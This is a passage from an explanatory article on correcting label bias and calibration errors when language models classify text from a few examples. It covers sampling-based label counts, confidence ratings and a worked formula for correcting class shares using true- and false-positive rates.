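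Removing a label prior can also make the model's confidence less accurate. Dhar and colleagues tested an earlier method that, like leave-one-out calibration, estimates the prior by holding out each demonstration. It raised Phi-4-mini's average calibration error from 25.7 to 27.8 points. When both the labels and the confidence need correcting, it is therefore better to correct the labels first.

### When the interface hides the probabilities

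All the label corrections above need a probability for every label, which many commercial interfaces do not provide. Some return only the 20 most likely tokens. That may be enough for "positive" and "negative", but not for a dataset with 77 kinds of banking question.

A user can instead ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the answers, and count the labels. Dhar and colleagues simulated this with 20 sampled answers per text and found that CalibFormer still worked well. Sampling helps less with a collapsed model. If "Positive" has a probability of 0.99, all 20 answers will be "Positive" 82% of the time. A label correction would have to distinguish a text with a 0.98 probability of "Positive" from one with 0.999, which takes hundreds of samples per text.

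A user who cannot see the model's probabilities can ask it to rate its confidence about each text on a scale, then use a few labelled examples to choose a cut-off. In Laubrock's tests, this could have helped Claude Opus 4.6 but not GPT-5.4-mini, whose ratings were mostly inversely related to the correct labels. The user can also change the label words or rebalance the demonstrations, but neither reliably removes the bias.

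If only the overall share of each class matters, a user can correct that share and leave the individual labels alone. This requires a labelled sample to estimate the true-positive rate TPR and the false-positive rate FPR. Rearranging the earlier formula for the measured rate y gives the true rate:

$$x = \frac{y - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

The film-review classifier labelled 75% of the reviews "Positive", with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.60. The corrected share is (0.75 − 0.60)/(0.90 − 0.60), or 50%, which matches the true share. The correction becomes less reliable as a model gets closer to collapse. With a TPR of 0.98 and an FPR of 0.95, an error of one percentage point in the share labelled "Positive" shifts the estimate by 33 points. If the model labels every review "Positive", both rates are 1 and the formula divides zero by zero.
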